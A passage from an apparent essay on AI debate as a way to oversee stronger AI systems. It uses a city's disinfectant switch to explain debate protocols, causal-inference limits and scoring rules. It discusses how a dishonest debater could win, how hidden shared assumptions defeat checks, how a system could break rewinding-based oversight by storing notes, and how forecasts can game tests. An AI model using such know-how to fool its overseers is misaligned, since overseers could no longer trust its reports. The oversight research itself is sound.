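The promised rewards are small. If ρ is 4 and *d* is 5, an honest Alice earns 1/4,096 per debate, and an Alice who is wrong on a fifth of the questions earns at most η more than four fifths of that. A second theorem covers what training could achieve. Suppose η is 2% of the honest reward, and training reaches a point where neither debater can gain much and Bob always responds well to Alice's strategy. Alice then answers more than 90% of questions correctly. But this requires her arguments to be unstable on no more than about one question in 200,000, and the factor 1/η² in the bound on Bob's size is about 42 billion. A trained Bob may need far less than this,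 since the bound comes from a worst-case proof. The theorem guarantees only that his effort grows comparably to Alice's. Developers should also update Bob several times for each update to Alice, so he can adapt to her.

### Picking a sub-claim at random

Li and colleagues simplify Bob's job further with a protocol in which he doesn't have to give any probabilities. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and states an answer to each. If these answers don't lead to her main claim under the aggregation rule, she loses at once. Bob then calculates ρ for her answers, and she loses if it exceeds a limit set in advance. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, and Alice has to split and defend that one. At the last level, a person answers the final query, and Alice wins if her answer matches.

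The calculation uses fractional block sensitivity, a measure from the study of how many inputs a program has to look at. Call a set of sub-claims an overturning set if changing Alice's answers to all of them would change the result. Give each overturning set *B* a weight *w_B* of zero or more. Then ρ is the solution to this linear program, meaning a maximisation in which the total and all the limits are simple sums:

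maximise the sum of all *w_B*, so that for every sub-claim the weights of the sets containing it add up to at most 1

Bob can choose which sub-claim to examine by solving the linear program's dual, a counterpart with the same optimal value. The dual gives each sub-claim *i* a weight *t_i* of zero or more and makes the total weight as small as possible, while requiring every overturning set to have a combined weight of at least 1. That smallest total is again ρ, and Bob picks sub-claim *i* with probability *t_i*/ρ.

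If Alice's main claim is false, some of her answers must be false, and correcting all of them would change the result. Her false answers are therefore an overturning set with combined weight at least 1. The total weight is ρ, so Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ, even if he doesn't know which answers are false. Over *d* levels, his chance of reaching a false final claim is at least ρ^(−*d*).

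Suppose, for example, that 99 studies have tested whether phosphate keeps lead low after a switch to chloramine, and the rule is to go with the majority. Alice says that 66 of them support her. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so Bob gives each of them a weight of 1/17 and ignores the other 33. The total is 66/17, or about 3.9. Each sub-claim here means that a particular study is sound and supports Alice. ρ depends on how comfortable her majority is:

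| Studies Alice says support her, out of 99 | Wrong answers needed to overturn the majority | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 |

If only 50 studies support her, a single bad one could decide the matter, and Bob can do no better than check all 50.

### What a small ρ saves

The saving depends on how ρ compares with the number of sub-claims in each split. The table shows a five-level debate, assuming every split has the same form and rounding ρ for the 66 studies up to 4.

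| How each claim depends on its sub-claims | Sub-claims | ρ | Claims at the bottom of the tree | ρ^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 studies agree | 99 | 4 | 9.5 billion | 1,024 |
| 50 of 99 studies agree | 99 | 50 | 9.5 billion | 312.5 million |
| Ten claims must all hold | 10 | 10 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Both halves of a calculation must be right | 2 | 2 | 32 | 32 |

With 66 of 99 studies, one run of the debate catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/1,024. About 1,000 runs catch it 63% of the time, and about 3,100 runs catch it 95% of the time. Each run needs at most one human answer, so this is still a lot of human work, but far less than checking 9.5 billion claims. When ten claims must all hold, ρ is 10, and the debate saves nothing. The halving trick also saves nothing, because a calculation is right only if both halves are. A debate of this kind takes less work than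 a full check only when the argument contains redundant evidence.

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better. They give the checker an honest Bob, a view of the whole tree and any conversation with Alice, and assume that the final queries are all different. Suppose ρ is the same at every split. If the checker makes *m* queries, there is always an alternative set of human answers that reverses the truth but has at most an *m*/ρ^*d* chance of changing the checker's behaviour. This is because, as in the odd-or-even counting problem, there is always some decisive group of answers that the checker rarely queries. To be right 90% of the time under both sets of answers, the checker needs at least 0.8 × ρ^*d* queries. With five levels, that is about 820 if ρ is 4 and 80,000 if ρ is 10.

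The bound doesn't contradict the 2023 theorems, because it counts Bob's queries as well as the judge's. In those theorems, the judge needs very few queries but Bob works through the whole calculation. Li and colleagues say the 2023 protocol could settle this kind of debate with one human answer, but only if the debaters worked through the entire tree.

The bound would not apply if somebody could look inside the black box, as the proof of IP = PSPACE does for ordinary calculations. That would take something like the program code of human judgement, and Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could adapt the proof's methods. They leave open whether Bob could do better by using his own ability to solve the problems that Alice can solve.

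### Does the judge need an opponent?

Bob contributes little to this protocol. He solves a linear program and picks at random, and the judge could do both. Chen and colleagues remove him. They argue that debate requires two equally capable AI systems with a real incentive to compete, one of which tells the truth, and that all of these conditions may fail in practice.

In the most efficient of their protocols for robust computations, the AI system runs the whole computation and records every oracle query and answer. It commits to this record with a cryptographic fingerprint, so it can't feasibly change an entry later. It then proves that the claimed result follows from the recorded answers. This step doesn't involve the oracle, so established proof methods apply. Finally, the judge puts a random sample of the recorded queries to the oracle himself.

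A robust result survives a few wrong answers, so it can be false only if many answers are wrong. For the 99 studies, at least 17 answers would have to be false, and checking 16 randomly chosen studies gives a 95% chance of finding a false one. Bob's sampling rule needs only 11 checks, because it skips the 33 studies that Alice doesn't rely on. The versions that use no cryptography take more of the judge's time, but they hold even against a cheat with unlimited computing power.

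*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the cryptography with a developer's unique ability to save an AI system's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question. The system can't adjust its second answer to fit the first. The number of queries is again proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the share of answers that can be wrong without changing the result.

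The experiments tested the protocol on computations that take a majority vote among many guesses. The oracle was a simple program that guesses a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. The computations made between 256 and 67 million queries, and the judge's check needed a median of about 76 queries at every size. The judge saved time only on computations with more than about seven million queries. On the largest computations, the AI system took about 60 times as long as running them directly. The AI system also had to supply all 67 million answers, so if the oracle were human judgement, it would have to predict what people would say. Soundness fails if a dishonest system can store notes somewhere that the developer doesn't restore, which is a concern for an AI agent with access to files or other machines.

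A single AI system still cannot replace a debate when the result depends on every answer being right, as Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved. Guan and colleagues add that no efficient check works for every computation with an oracle, even if the judge only has to catch cheaters who have limited computing power. In the 50-link chain, if Bob knows which link is broken, he can settle the matter with one query. A truthful opponent is therefore most valuable when one wrong claim can change the answer, as long as he knows where the argument fails.

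### The city's evidence as a pool and as a chain

The two sides in the chloramine debate can support the same conclusion with arguments that differ greatly in sturdiness. Suppose Alice argues from the 40 utilities that have already switched, 32 of which kept lead low. If the rule requires more than half to have kept lead low, 12 of those 32 reports would have to be wrong to overturn the result, so ρ is 32/12, or about 2.7. To choose a report to check, Bob only needs to know how the argument fits together.

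If Alice argues from the mechanism instead, she needs all 50 links of the chain, so ρ is 50. The Lipschitz constant *K* can also be close to 50 for this chain, but it describes how errors grow through a whole calculation with random steps, while ρ describes a single split and allows for errors that coincide in the worst possible way.

The answer to the council's question is yes only if by-products fall and lead doesn't rise, so the two arguments must be combined and their values of ρ added. If the by-products argument rests on 66 of 99 studies and the lead argument on the 40 utilities, the total is about 6.5. If the lead argument rests on the 50-link chain instead, the total is about 54, and Bob spends 93% of his checks on the chain. The linear program assigns more of his checks to the claims that could most easily overturn the conclusion.

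The "no" side has a much easier task because it needs only one broken link. Suppose Alice answers no because phosphate won't reach the dead-end mains, and accepts the other 49 links. Her result changes only if her answer about phosphate changes, so ρ is 1 and Bob has only one claim to examine.

Alice can sometimes avoid a chain by choosing different evidence. A pipe experiment with the city's own water tests many links at once, and a large set of independent experiments could support the conclusion without a separate claim about each reaction. Similarly, the evidence for a software change could be a large set of overlapping tests rather than an explanation of every line. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that an honest Alice needs only one sturdy argument, even if all her other possible arguments are fragile. But she can't always find one. If the city has an unusual mix of pipes, for example,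 she has few comparable cities to cite.

### When neither debater knows the answer

The completeness guarantee assumes that an honest Alice can answer every sub-claim that might come up. If she can't, even a sturdy argument doesn't help her. For example, neither debater can answer the sub-claim "the next two summers will be mild".

Suppose Bob honestly gives a 60% probability that lead stays low, and Alice answers yes. She has no reason to think his figure is too high or too low, so she expects reward only from the opening draw, which matches her answer 60% of the time. Her average reward is therefore 60% of what she would get for a claim she could prove. If the debates in training are mostly like this, the developer will see that her average reward is below 1/ρ^(*d*+1) and conclude that the guarantee doesn't apply. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Alice has to answer yes or no to every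 sub-claim, so she can't express uncertainty and has to guess.

A debate that refuses unsupported claims protects the council from a confident but false "lead will stay low", but it can also block a true claim. Chloramine might cut by-products without raising lead, and the only available argument for that might be a 50-link chain. An honest Alice could then lose, or earn no more than a dishonest one. A council that waits for a proven "yes" would keep using chlorine, and residents would go on drinking the by-products. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this loss because their protocol can't tell true claims from false ones when both rest on unstable arguments.

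If Alice answers that lead will rise, she needs a sturdy argument too, and she may not have one. Training on such questions would teach her to prefer the answer with the most redundant evidence. That answer is often right, but researchers produce the most evidence about the questions that are easiest to study.

### Do fragile arguments deserve suspicion?

Both groups regard the restriction to sturdy arguments as reasonable in itself. Li and colleagues say people should be very suspicious of an argument that changes with any single piece of evidence but relies on fuzzy human judgement at every step. Suppose each judgement is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others. An argument that needs ten judgements to be right would then have all ten right only about 60% of the time. A reviewer assessing 66 supporting studies would misjudge about three on average, far fewer than the 17 it would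 take to overturn the majority.

This reasoning depends on how unreliable each step is. A mathematical proof fails if any step is wrong, but people trust proofs because each step is almost certain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that problems divide into two groups: precise ones, where debaters could supply proofs that a computer checks, and ones with plentiful noisy evidence, which suit their protocol. The plan for the city's water fits neither group. Some of its links are simple facts, such as whether a valve is open, and an engineer can check ten of these in a day. Others, such as whether the scale will stay hard, are uncertain and have little evidence. A short chain of checkable facts deserves little suspicion, and the council should check every link.

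A more serious objection is that sturdy arguments can be wrong too, because many studies can share one flaw. Suppose all 66 studies that support Alice used new lead pipes, which the reviewers wrongly accept as a stand-in for the city's old ones. The reviewers will accept whichever study Bob picks, so Alice will win with a ρ of 3.9. Her argument looks sturdy because ρ counts how many answers would have to be wrong, but one mistaken assumption can make all 66 wrong. The studies lack the independence that would make them stronger than ten links.

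The council can reduce this risk by making the shared assumption a separate sub-claim. The rule would then require both that most studies support Alice and that new pipes are a fair stand-in for old ones. This raises ρ to about 4.9, because overturning the new sub-claim alone overturns the result. Bob, who would never have picked it under the first rule, now picks it about one time in five, and the debate can move on to tests of pipes from the city's own streets.

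With a limit of 4 on ρ, Alice would lose under the improved rule but pass under the one that hides the assumption, so a debater who wants to win has a reason to leave out shared assumptions. Li and colleagues avoid this incentive by assuming that everyone agrees on the aggregation rule before the debate begins. The council has to deal with it, because whether new pipes can stand in for old ones depends on what makes lead scale dissolve, and engineers who disagree about that will not accept the same rule.

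## Check whether the causal model is agreed

Two engineers can accept every test result in the chloramine file and still disagree about what the results imply together. The recursive protocols don't allow for that disagreement, because both debaters accept an aggregation rule before they start. The guarantees hold only if that rule is right. A small ρ means that a few wrong sub-answers wouldn't change the rule's result much, but it doesn't show that the rule is right.

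### What the protocols take for granted

Li and colleagues put the requirement into a definition. The rule is a simple program that takes a claim, its sub-claims and an answer to each sub-claim. It can reject the split, in which case the debater who proposed it loses. If it accepts the split, it must return the right answer to the claim whenever the answers to the sub-claims are right. A person must be able to check easily that the rule has this property.

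Adding up the primes in two ranges passes this test. Bob's sampling works only because the property guarantees that if Alice's main answer is false, at least one of her sub-answers is false too. If the rule is wrong, all her sub-answers can be true while her main answer is false. Bob's chance of reaching a false final claim then drops from at least ρ^(−*d*) to zero, and repeating the debate doesn't raise it.

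The examples in these papers avoid the problem because their questions are convenient. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether most of the scientific literature supports the efficacy of a drug. A majority vote over the studies answers that question by definition, but it doesn't show whether the drug works, because doctors in those studies may have given it mostly to patients who were already recovering. Inferring from the literature that the drug works requires a claim about causes.

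The rule in Alice's argument from the 40 utilities has the same gap. A judge can check that there were 32 successes, but the inference from those utilities to this city is a causal claim that no sub-claim states.

### One set of numbers, two verdicts

The following numbers are invented. Suppose 700 water districts have faced the choice between chlorine and chloramine, and half switched. Inspectors sorted the districts into two groups by the condition of their pipes. A good result means lead stayed low for two years.

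| Good results | Switched | Did not switch |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) |
| Group 2 | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) |
| All districts | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) |

The districts that switched did better within each group but worse overall. This is because results are poorer in group 2 whichever disinfectant is used, and 263 of the 350 districts that switched are in group 2, compared with 80 of the 350 that did not.

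Alice says that group 2 consists of districts with old pipes. The pipes were old before anybody chose a disinfectant, and districts with old pipes switched more often. A fair comparison has to give both sides the same mix of pipes. Group 1 makes up 51% of all 700 districts and group 2 makes up 49%, so she applies those shares to both columns:

- Switched: 0.51 × 93.1% + 0.49 × 73.0% = 83.3%
- Did not switch: 0.51 × 86.7% + 0.49 × 68.8% = 77.9%

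Switching wins by more than five percentage points.

Bob says that group 2 consists of districts where the scale inside the pipes is damaged, and that the switch to chloramine did most of the damage, raising the share of damaged districts from 23% to 75%. Alice's method compares damaged districts with other damaged districts, so it leaves out the harm the council is asking about. If the districts were otherwise alike before the switch, the totals are the right comparison, and keeping chlorine does better, at 82.6% to 78.0%.

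Alice and Bob agree on all 700 reports, so a judge could check every one and still not know who is right. Knowing how many reports would have to be wrong to reverse each result wouldn't help either. It would take at least nine for Alice's comparison and at least 17 for Bob's, but swapping one rule for the other reverses the verdict even if every report is correct.

Here the judge can ask when the inspectors visited. If they surveyed the pipes before the switch, the switch cannot have caused what they saw, so Bob's account fails. If they came afterwards, group 2 may contain both pipes that were always poor and pipes that chloramine damaged, and neither rule is right. Even early surveys would not prove Alice's rule, because the districts that switched may also have had unrecorded advantages, such as better-trained staff or less corrosive water.

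### Why more data would not settle it

In general, a larger set of records would not show which debater is right. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves a theorem that establishes this. The paper sorts questions into three layers, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The first layer is about seeing, for example how often lead is low in cities that use chloramine. The second is about doing, such as how often lead would be low if every city had to use chloramine. The third is about imagining, such as whether a resident whose tap had high lead would have had clean water if her city had kept chlorine.

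All three layers come from one mathematical object, a structural causal model. It contains the variables that people observe, background variables that they don't, a function that sets each observed variable, and probabilities for the background variables. Modeling an action means replacing a function with a constant. If every city must switch, for example, the choice of disinfectant no longer depends on the age of a city's pipes or anything else.

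According to the causal hierarchy theorem, the layers almost never collapse, meaning that complete knowledge of one layer almost never fixes all the answers in the layer above. Formally, the models where any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero, so a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one of them. Collapse between seeing and doing never occurs, because for every causal model there is another that produces the same observations but different effects of acting.

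One of their examples, which they tell about a medical treatment, works just as well for cities. Suppose cities come in four equally common kinds:

| What happened | Lead if the city had chosen the other disinfectant, in world A | The same, in world B |
|---|---|---|
| Switched, lead low | Low | Low |
| Switched, lead high | High | High |
| Kept chlorine, lead low | Low | Low |
| Kept chlorine, lead high | High | Low |

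In both worlds, half of the cities that switched have low lead, and so do half of those that kept chlorine. In world A, the disinfectant makes no difference. In world B, switching would have lowered lead in the cities that kept chlorine and had high lead, which are a quarter of all cities. If every city had to switch, half of them would have low lead in world A and three quarters in world B. The two worlds have the same records however many cities there are. Dates don't distinguish them either, because the switch comes before the lead samples in both.

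The direction of an effect can also reverse. In another of their examples, survival was 43 percentage points higher among patients who took a drug than among those who did not. The drug had gone mostly to patients it could help, and giving it to everybody would have lowered survival from 40% to 25%.

This matters more for debate than a shortage of computing power would, because the theorems about debate show how a weak judge can use the computing power of two stronger debaters. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that the causal layers are unrelated to the usual rankings of computing power. Someone whose information all belongs to one layer cannot answer questions about the next with any amount of time, memory or data. If a debate draws only on records of what cities chose and what happened, unlimited debaters have no advantage over limited ones. In such a debate, Bob in world A could accept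 every fact that an honest Alice could show the judge in world B.

Two recent papers measure how much observational data leaves out about interventions. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of causal models in which a description of constant length can answer every question about observations, but one that answers every question about interventions grows with the square of the models' size, even with infinite observational data. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies models that predict the same observations and calculates how much is needed beyond observation to tell them apart.

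We can still learn about causes from records, as Bareinboim and colleagues say, and much of their field consists of finding assumptions that make this possible. If the council knows that pipe age is the only thing that influenced both the choice of disinfectant and the lead, Alice's calculation gives the right effect. But that assumption has to come from somewhere other than the records.

### When each debater brings a model

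Perhaps the judge could listen to both causal accounts and pick the better one. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies a similar contest in economics, in which the data are public and nobody can alter them. Persuaders offer models, which are ways of interpreting the data, and the audience prefers the model that better explains the data given what it already believed.

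Adopting a model that fits the evidence well cannot move a judge's belief far. Suppose a judge starts at 50% that the city can switch safely. Alice's model, which is the true one in this invented example, gives the record of 32 successes in 40 a probability of 40% if switching is safe here and 10% if it isn't. The judge starts at 50%, so the model's fit is the simple average of these two probabilities, 25%. Adopting the model moves the judge to 80%, because 0.5 × 40% is 20%, which is 80% of 25%.

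Bob replies that only utilities with sound pipes were willing to switch, so a record like this was 90% likely whether or not the switch is safe here. His model has a fit of 90%, so the judge prefers it and the judge's belief stays at 50%. Alice can't win by improving her fit. Any model that moves a judge from 50% to 80% can have a fit of at most 50/80, or 62.5%, and one that moves him to 95% can reach only 53%. A model fits perfectly only if the record was certain to occur whether or not the switch is safe, and in that case the judge's belief doesn't change.

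This is why Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that competition tends to neutralise the data. Competition protects the audience from the extreme story a lone persuader could tell, since a rival can offer a duller one that fits the data better, but it doesn't lead the audience to the truth. In the working-paper version, they note that a wrong model often beats the true one because it fits better, and in the published version they add that an audience is easiest to mislead when the true model fits poorly. In the example, the judge should end up at 80%, but a debate leaves him where he started.

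Unlike this audience, a debate judge can hide ten of the 40 reports, make both debaters predict them, and discard a model that fits only the data its author had already seen. This guards against explanations made up after the event, but it doesn't help him tell worlds A and B apart, because both predict the hidden reports equally well.

Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler's 2020 model of competing narratives describes a different audience. According to *False Narratives and Political Mobilization* (2022), the model's basic idea is that political stories are causal models that people adopt through motivated reasoning. The stories can differ in which variables they include. *Narratives in economics* (2021) gives the example of a story in which US trade policy affects imports from China, which in turn affect US employment. Rival politicians may replace the middle variable or rearrange the chain.

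According to *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), the model implies that no narrative can survive alone, even the true one. Its example is an epidemic in which some people believe that masks reduce transmission and others believe that they do nothing. Each narrative becomes more attractive when the other is popular. When few people wear masks and the disease is spreading, the second narrative gives people no way to reduce transmission, so they move to the first. When most people wear masks and transmission is low, the second becomes attractive because it implies that transmission would be just as low without masks.

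Competition here corrects only the monopoly of a single narrative. People in the model choose the story that promises the best outcome. A debate judge has no obvious reason to do this, since a judge whose verdict only trains an AI system gains nothing from hopeful answers. A council that has promised voters cleaner water at no extra cost might be more like the public in Eliaz and Spiegler's model. According to the same survey of mental models, the theory's empirical accuracy is disputed.

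*Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026) reviews some experiments on how people choose between models. In some, many participants relied only on the best-fitting model, as Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume. In others, participants who could not identify the right model reasoned from the worst case. The paper also cites experiments showing that ready-made causal stories change people's beliefs. A trained judge may do better than these ordinary participants, and may also need to, since he would face AI systems that have practised.

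### Proving that there is no link

Burkovskaya and Starkov's own model comes closer to a debate. The persuader cannot falsify data, much as a debater cannot do so undetected against a capable opponent. She chooses which variables to reveal and offers a causal model that links them. The audience sees the exact statistical relations between the revealed variables. A naive audience accepts any model consistent with those relations, so the persuader can convince it that one variable affects another whenever the two are correlated. A sophisticated audience accepts a causal link only when the data rule out every rival causal account of the revealed variables.

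Even the sophisticated audience can reach a false conclusion from true facts. In one example, an MBA does nothing for earnings, but ability and social skills raise both a person's chance of taking the degree and their pay, so people with the degree tend to earn more. A business school then tells an employee about one more variable, job experience. Experience is unrelated to the degree across all employees, but the two are related among people with the same earnings. With only these three variables, the only explanation that fits is that the degree and experience both raise earnings, so the employee accepts it.

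The employer now tries to correct the mistake by revealing that ability influences both the degree and earnings. The employee agrees, looks again at people of equal ability, and still finds a relation between the degree and earnings, because social skills are still hidden. The employer has to reveal every common cause to remove the false link, whereas the school needed only one variable.

This is a serious handicap for Bob, who could win the earlier debates by finding one error. Suppose Alice argues from records that chloramine lowers lead, when in fact well-run utilities both choose chloramine and maintain their pipes. Bob can point to good management as a common cause, but chloramine and low lead may still be correlated because richer cities also do both. He has to find every such cause and have data on each.

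Burkovskaya and Starkov also prove that nobody can persuade a sophisticated audience that causation runs in the reverse of its true direction. But that audience reaches conclusions only because it ignores hidden variables. A judge who always allows for them will never be fooled by the business school's story, and he will also never accept any causal claim from records alone.

### Debating the assumptions

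One reply is to make the causal assumptions part of the debate. Alice would have to state as sub-claims that the pipe surveys came before the switch, that older pipes made a switch more likely, and that nothing else influenced both the choice to switch and the lead. The judge can check the survey dates and use the records to see whether districts with old pipes switched more often.

Debate seems suited to the remaining sub-claim, that nothing else matters, because Bob can refute it with a single example. If he produces records showing that the districts that switched also had softer water, the sub-claim is false and Alice loses. That is fair if the question is whether her argument is sound, but it doesn't tell the council whether switching raises lead, because the effect might be just as large after she allows for soft water. If Alice can revise her argument, Bob has to find another common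 cause, and they are back in the employer's position. If she can't, an honest Alice will lose nearly every debate about real records, because she will almost always have left something out.

Bob may also fail to find an example that exists. The judge then knows that a capable opponent looked for a hidden cause and found none. This is some evidence that there isn't one, but its strength depends on Bob's knowledge of water systems, and the debate theorems don't measure that strength.

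For questions in the third layer, no search would be enough. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves that any assumption strong enough to support arbitrary conclusions about what would have happened can't be verified statistically, even by someone who can run every possible experiment. Bareinboim and colleagues give two models that agree on all observations and all experiments, and in both the treatment makes no difference on average. Yet if a patient took the treatment and died, that patient would certainly have died without it in one model and certainly have lived in the other.

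The council's question belongs to the second layer, so this result doesn't block it. If a family later sued and asked whether its own child would have been exposed to lead if the city had kept chlorine, the result would block that question. Two debaters with perfect experimental data could still disagree about the answer, but only over their assumptions.

### Running an experiment

An experiment can provide information that the records lack. Suppose a coin toss had decided which of the 700 districts in the invented example switched. Old pipes would then be about equally common in the districts that switched and those that didn't, and so would good management, soft water and anything nobody thought of. Alice and Bob would no longer need to agree on how to interpret the two groups, because the totals would be the right comparison whether pipe age came first or the switch damaged the scale.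 If a coin toss decided which cities switched in worlds A and B, half of the switched cities would have low lead in one world and three quarters would in the other.

The experiment replaces a disputed causal claim with the fact that districts were assigned by coin toss, which a judge can verify in the trial's records. Both sides then have reason to accept the rule "compare the totals", and the protocols are well suited to debate over the remaining details. For instance, Bob can look for a district that ignored its assignment or a laboratory that mislabelled samples.

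The council doesn't have 700 districts, and residents may not want their water treatment chosen at random. The practical substitute is to use rigs with old pipes. The engineers can randomly assign chlorine or chloramine to each pipe, so the causal claim about those pipes needs few assumptions. Claiming that the city's taps will behave like the rigs still requires assumptions, because the rigs don't reproduce summer conditions, neglected dead-end mains or occasional dosing errors at the treatment plant.

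### Staying within an agreed theory

If the debaters accept the same causal model, the question turns back into a calculation. Bareinboim (2025) describes a "causal inference engine", a procedure that takes a question, a model and a set of data, and determines whether the assumptions and data are enough to compute the answer. They are enough with Alice's model and the invented table, and the result is 83.3% against 77.9%. Two debaters could argue about every step of that computation under the 2023 theorems, and the guarantee would cover the statement "if this model is right, switching is better".

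The council could therefore limit debate to questions that an agreed model can settle, and treat anything else as unanswered. Irving defended a similar restriction in a public exchange with a critic who worried that people accept bad philosophical arguments and are hard to talk out of them. His analogy is Newtonian physics. Suppose people have theory A, which works within certain limits, and AI systems have found a better theory B that nobody can explain to human judges. People still know the range of energies and distances over which they have tested theory A. A debater can win by arguing that a question lies outside that range, and judges can assess that argument more easily than theory B itself.

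The drawback is what Irving calls a capability cap. The AI systems know theory B, but people cannot use it, so some questions with known answers go unanswered. Irving accepts that this is tolerable only if nobody needs perfect solutions, and that things would be different if AI systems were competing and theory B gave a decisive edge. The critic doubts that people can describe the limits of their theories accurately enough, and asks what would happen if a debate relied on Newtonian physics for every physics question.

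For a city, the cap means that an AI system might correctly foresee that chloramine is safe for its pipes and still have to answer "the agreed chemistry doesn't cover this". The city would then keep having by-products in its water until somebody ran the tests. That is a small harm compared with lead in the water, but the safeguard works only if somebody notices when a question falls outside the theory. Forecasters who argue such questions at length often stay divided, which is one sign that no agreed theory covers them. Agreement is weaker evidence that a theory does cover them, because both sides can share a model with a piece missing.

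### Washington, D.C.

Washington made the change the council is considering. In November 2000, the federally run Washington Aqueduct, which treats the city's water, replaced chlorine with chloramine to keep by-products within legal limits. By 2002, more than a tenth of sampled homes had lead above 15 micrograms per litre, the level at which federal rules require a utility to act. Many residents learned of the problem only from newspaper reports in early 2004. That August, the Aqueduct began adding phosphate throughout the system, and lead levels came down.

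The chemistry became clear afterwards. Years of strong chlorine had left a crust of lead dioxide, a highly insoluble form of lead, inside the city's lead pipes. The crust broke down after the switch by the mechanism EPA's workbook now describes for utilities. Switzer and colleagues reproduced the central step in experiments with thin lead films.

If two AI systems had debated the switch in 2000 using the rule that lead stays low when the water's acidity and mineral content are within the recommended range, Alice could have listed accurate measurements, and Bob would have sampled them and found nothing false. The debate could have ended with a correct final query and the wrong forecast, because the rule left out the disinfectant's effect on the crust. Bob could have won only by challenging the rule, and for that he would have needed to know what was on the inside of the pipes.

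He would not have needed to know the chemistry to propose a test. Running water with chlorine through half of a set of old city pipes, and water with chloramine through the other half, could have shown the rise in lead before any chemist had explained it. The events in the city were weaker evidence about the cause. Lead rose after the switch, but other things may also have changed in those two years. It fell after phosphate was added, but phosphate reduces lead from several kinds of scale, so the fall fits more than one account of where the lead came from. The film experiments were more informative because the researchers could change the disinfectant and keep everything else the same.

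The council now has a theory that Washington lacked. It covers pipes with lead dioxide scale, so the city's first step is to dig up some lead pipes and have a chemist identify the scale inside them. If it is lead dioxide, both debaters should accept that switching without phosphate is dangerous, and they can argue about the dose. If it is some other scale, Washington's experience is much less relevant, and the debaters still need a rig.

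## Score predictions when outcomes arrive

Whatever the council finds inside its pipes, the judge cannot check on the day of the debate whether lead will stay low for two years. He can, however, write down each debater's prediction, wait for the tap samples, and reward the debaters according to the results. Statisticians and economists have worked out which rewards make honest forecasting the best strategy, and when a record of past forecasts reveals who knows something. Some of the theorems about these records resemble debate theorems.

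### Paying for an honest probability

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a payment or a penalty. The Brier score, which goes back to the statistician Glenn Brier, is a penalty. It is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose Alice believes there is an 80% chance that lead will stay low:

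| Chance Alice states | Penalty if lead stays low | Penalty if lead rises | Average penalty she expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

She does best by stating what she believes. If she believes the chance is *p* and states *q*, her expected penalty is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². She can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when *q* = *p*.

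*Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) defines a scoring rule as proper if a forecaster can never expect a better score by stating something other than her true belief. The rule is strictly proper if every other statement has a worse expected score. The Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, is strictly proper. The unsquared gap isn't proper. If Alice believed an event was 80% likely, she would expect a penalty of 0.32 for saying 80% and only 0.20 for saying 100%, so she would exaggerate.

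These calculations assume that the forecaster cares only about her average score. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) points out that this depends on her attitude to risk, and that it is difficult in practice to choose a rule that reflects that attitude. The assumption can easily fail in a debate, because a debate has a winner. Suppose Bob has said 70%, and the debater with the smaller Brier penalty wins. If Alice says any number above 70%, she wins if lead stays low and loses if it rises. Her chance of winning is therefore 80% whether she says 71% or 100%, so she has no reason to prefer her honest figure of 80%. The judge can fix this by scoring her as Bob's penalty minus her own. The game is still zero-sum, and since she can't change Bob's penalty, she again does best by saying 80%.

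### How an ignorant forecaster passes a test

A good score doesn't show that the forecaster knew much. A perfectly informed forecaster of coin tosses has an average penalty of 0.25, and an ignorant forecaster of something that almost always happens can have a far lower one. The judge might instead test whether the stated probabilities were right. The usual test is calibration. If the forecaster is calibrated, lead stayed low in about 80% of the months for which they said 80%, and the same holds for every other probability they gave.

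Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, show how to cheat on a simpler test. Each month, a forecaster states the chance that lead will be low, and she passes if her average forecast ends up close to the share of months in which it was. She can pass without knowing anything about pipes. She says 50% in the first month, then 100% whenever her forecasts so far have been too low on average and 0% whenever they have been too high. The sum of her forecasts then always differs by exactly 0.5 from the number of months with low lead, so after 100 months her average is within half a percentage point of the true share.

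Full calibration is harder to fake, but Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who chooses her statements partly at random can become calibrated on any sequence of outcomes. The game theorist Sergiu Hart therefore recommends judging expertise by the Brier score, the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. Refinement measures how well the forecaster sorts the months into groups. If lead is low in half of all months, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. One who says 90% for half of the months and 10% for the others, and whose percentages match the outcomes in both groups, is also calibrated but has a better score of 0.09.

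Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that changing the test doesn't help. Suppose a test ends after a fixed number of periods and has at least a 1 − ε probability of passing a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Then a forecaster who knows nothing about the process can also pass with at least that probability, whatever sequence of outcomes occurs. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), which introduced the property that Bob's estimates need in prover-estimator debate, calls this theorem a signal result.

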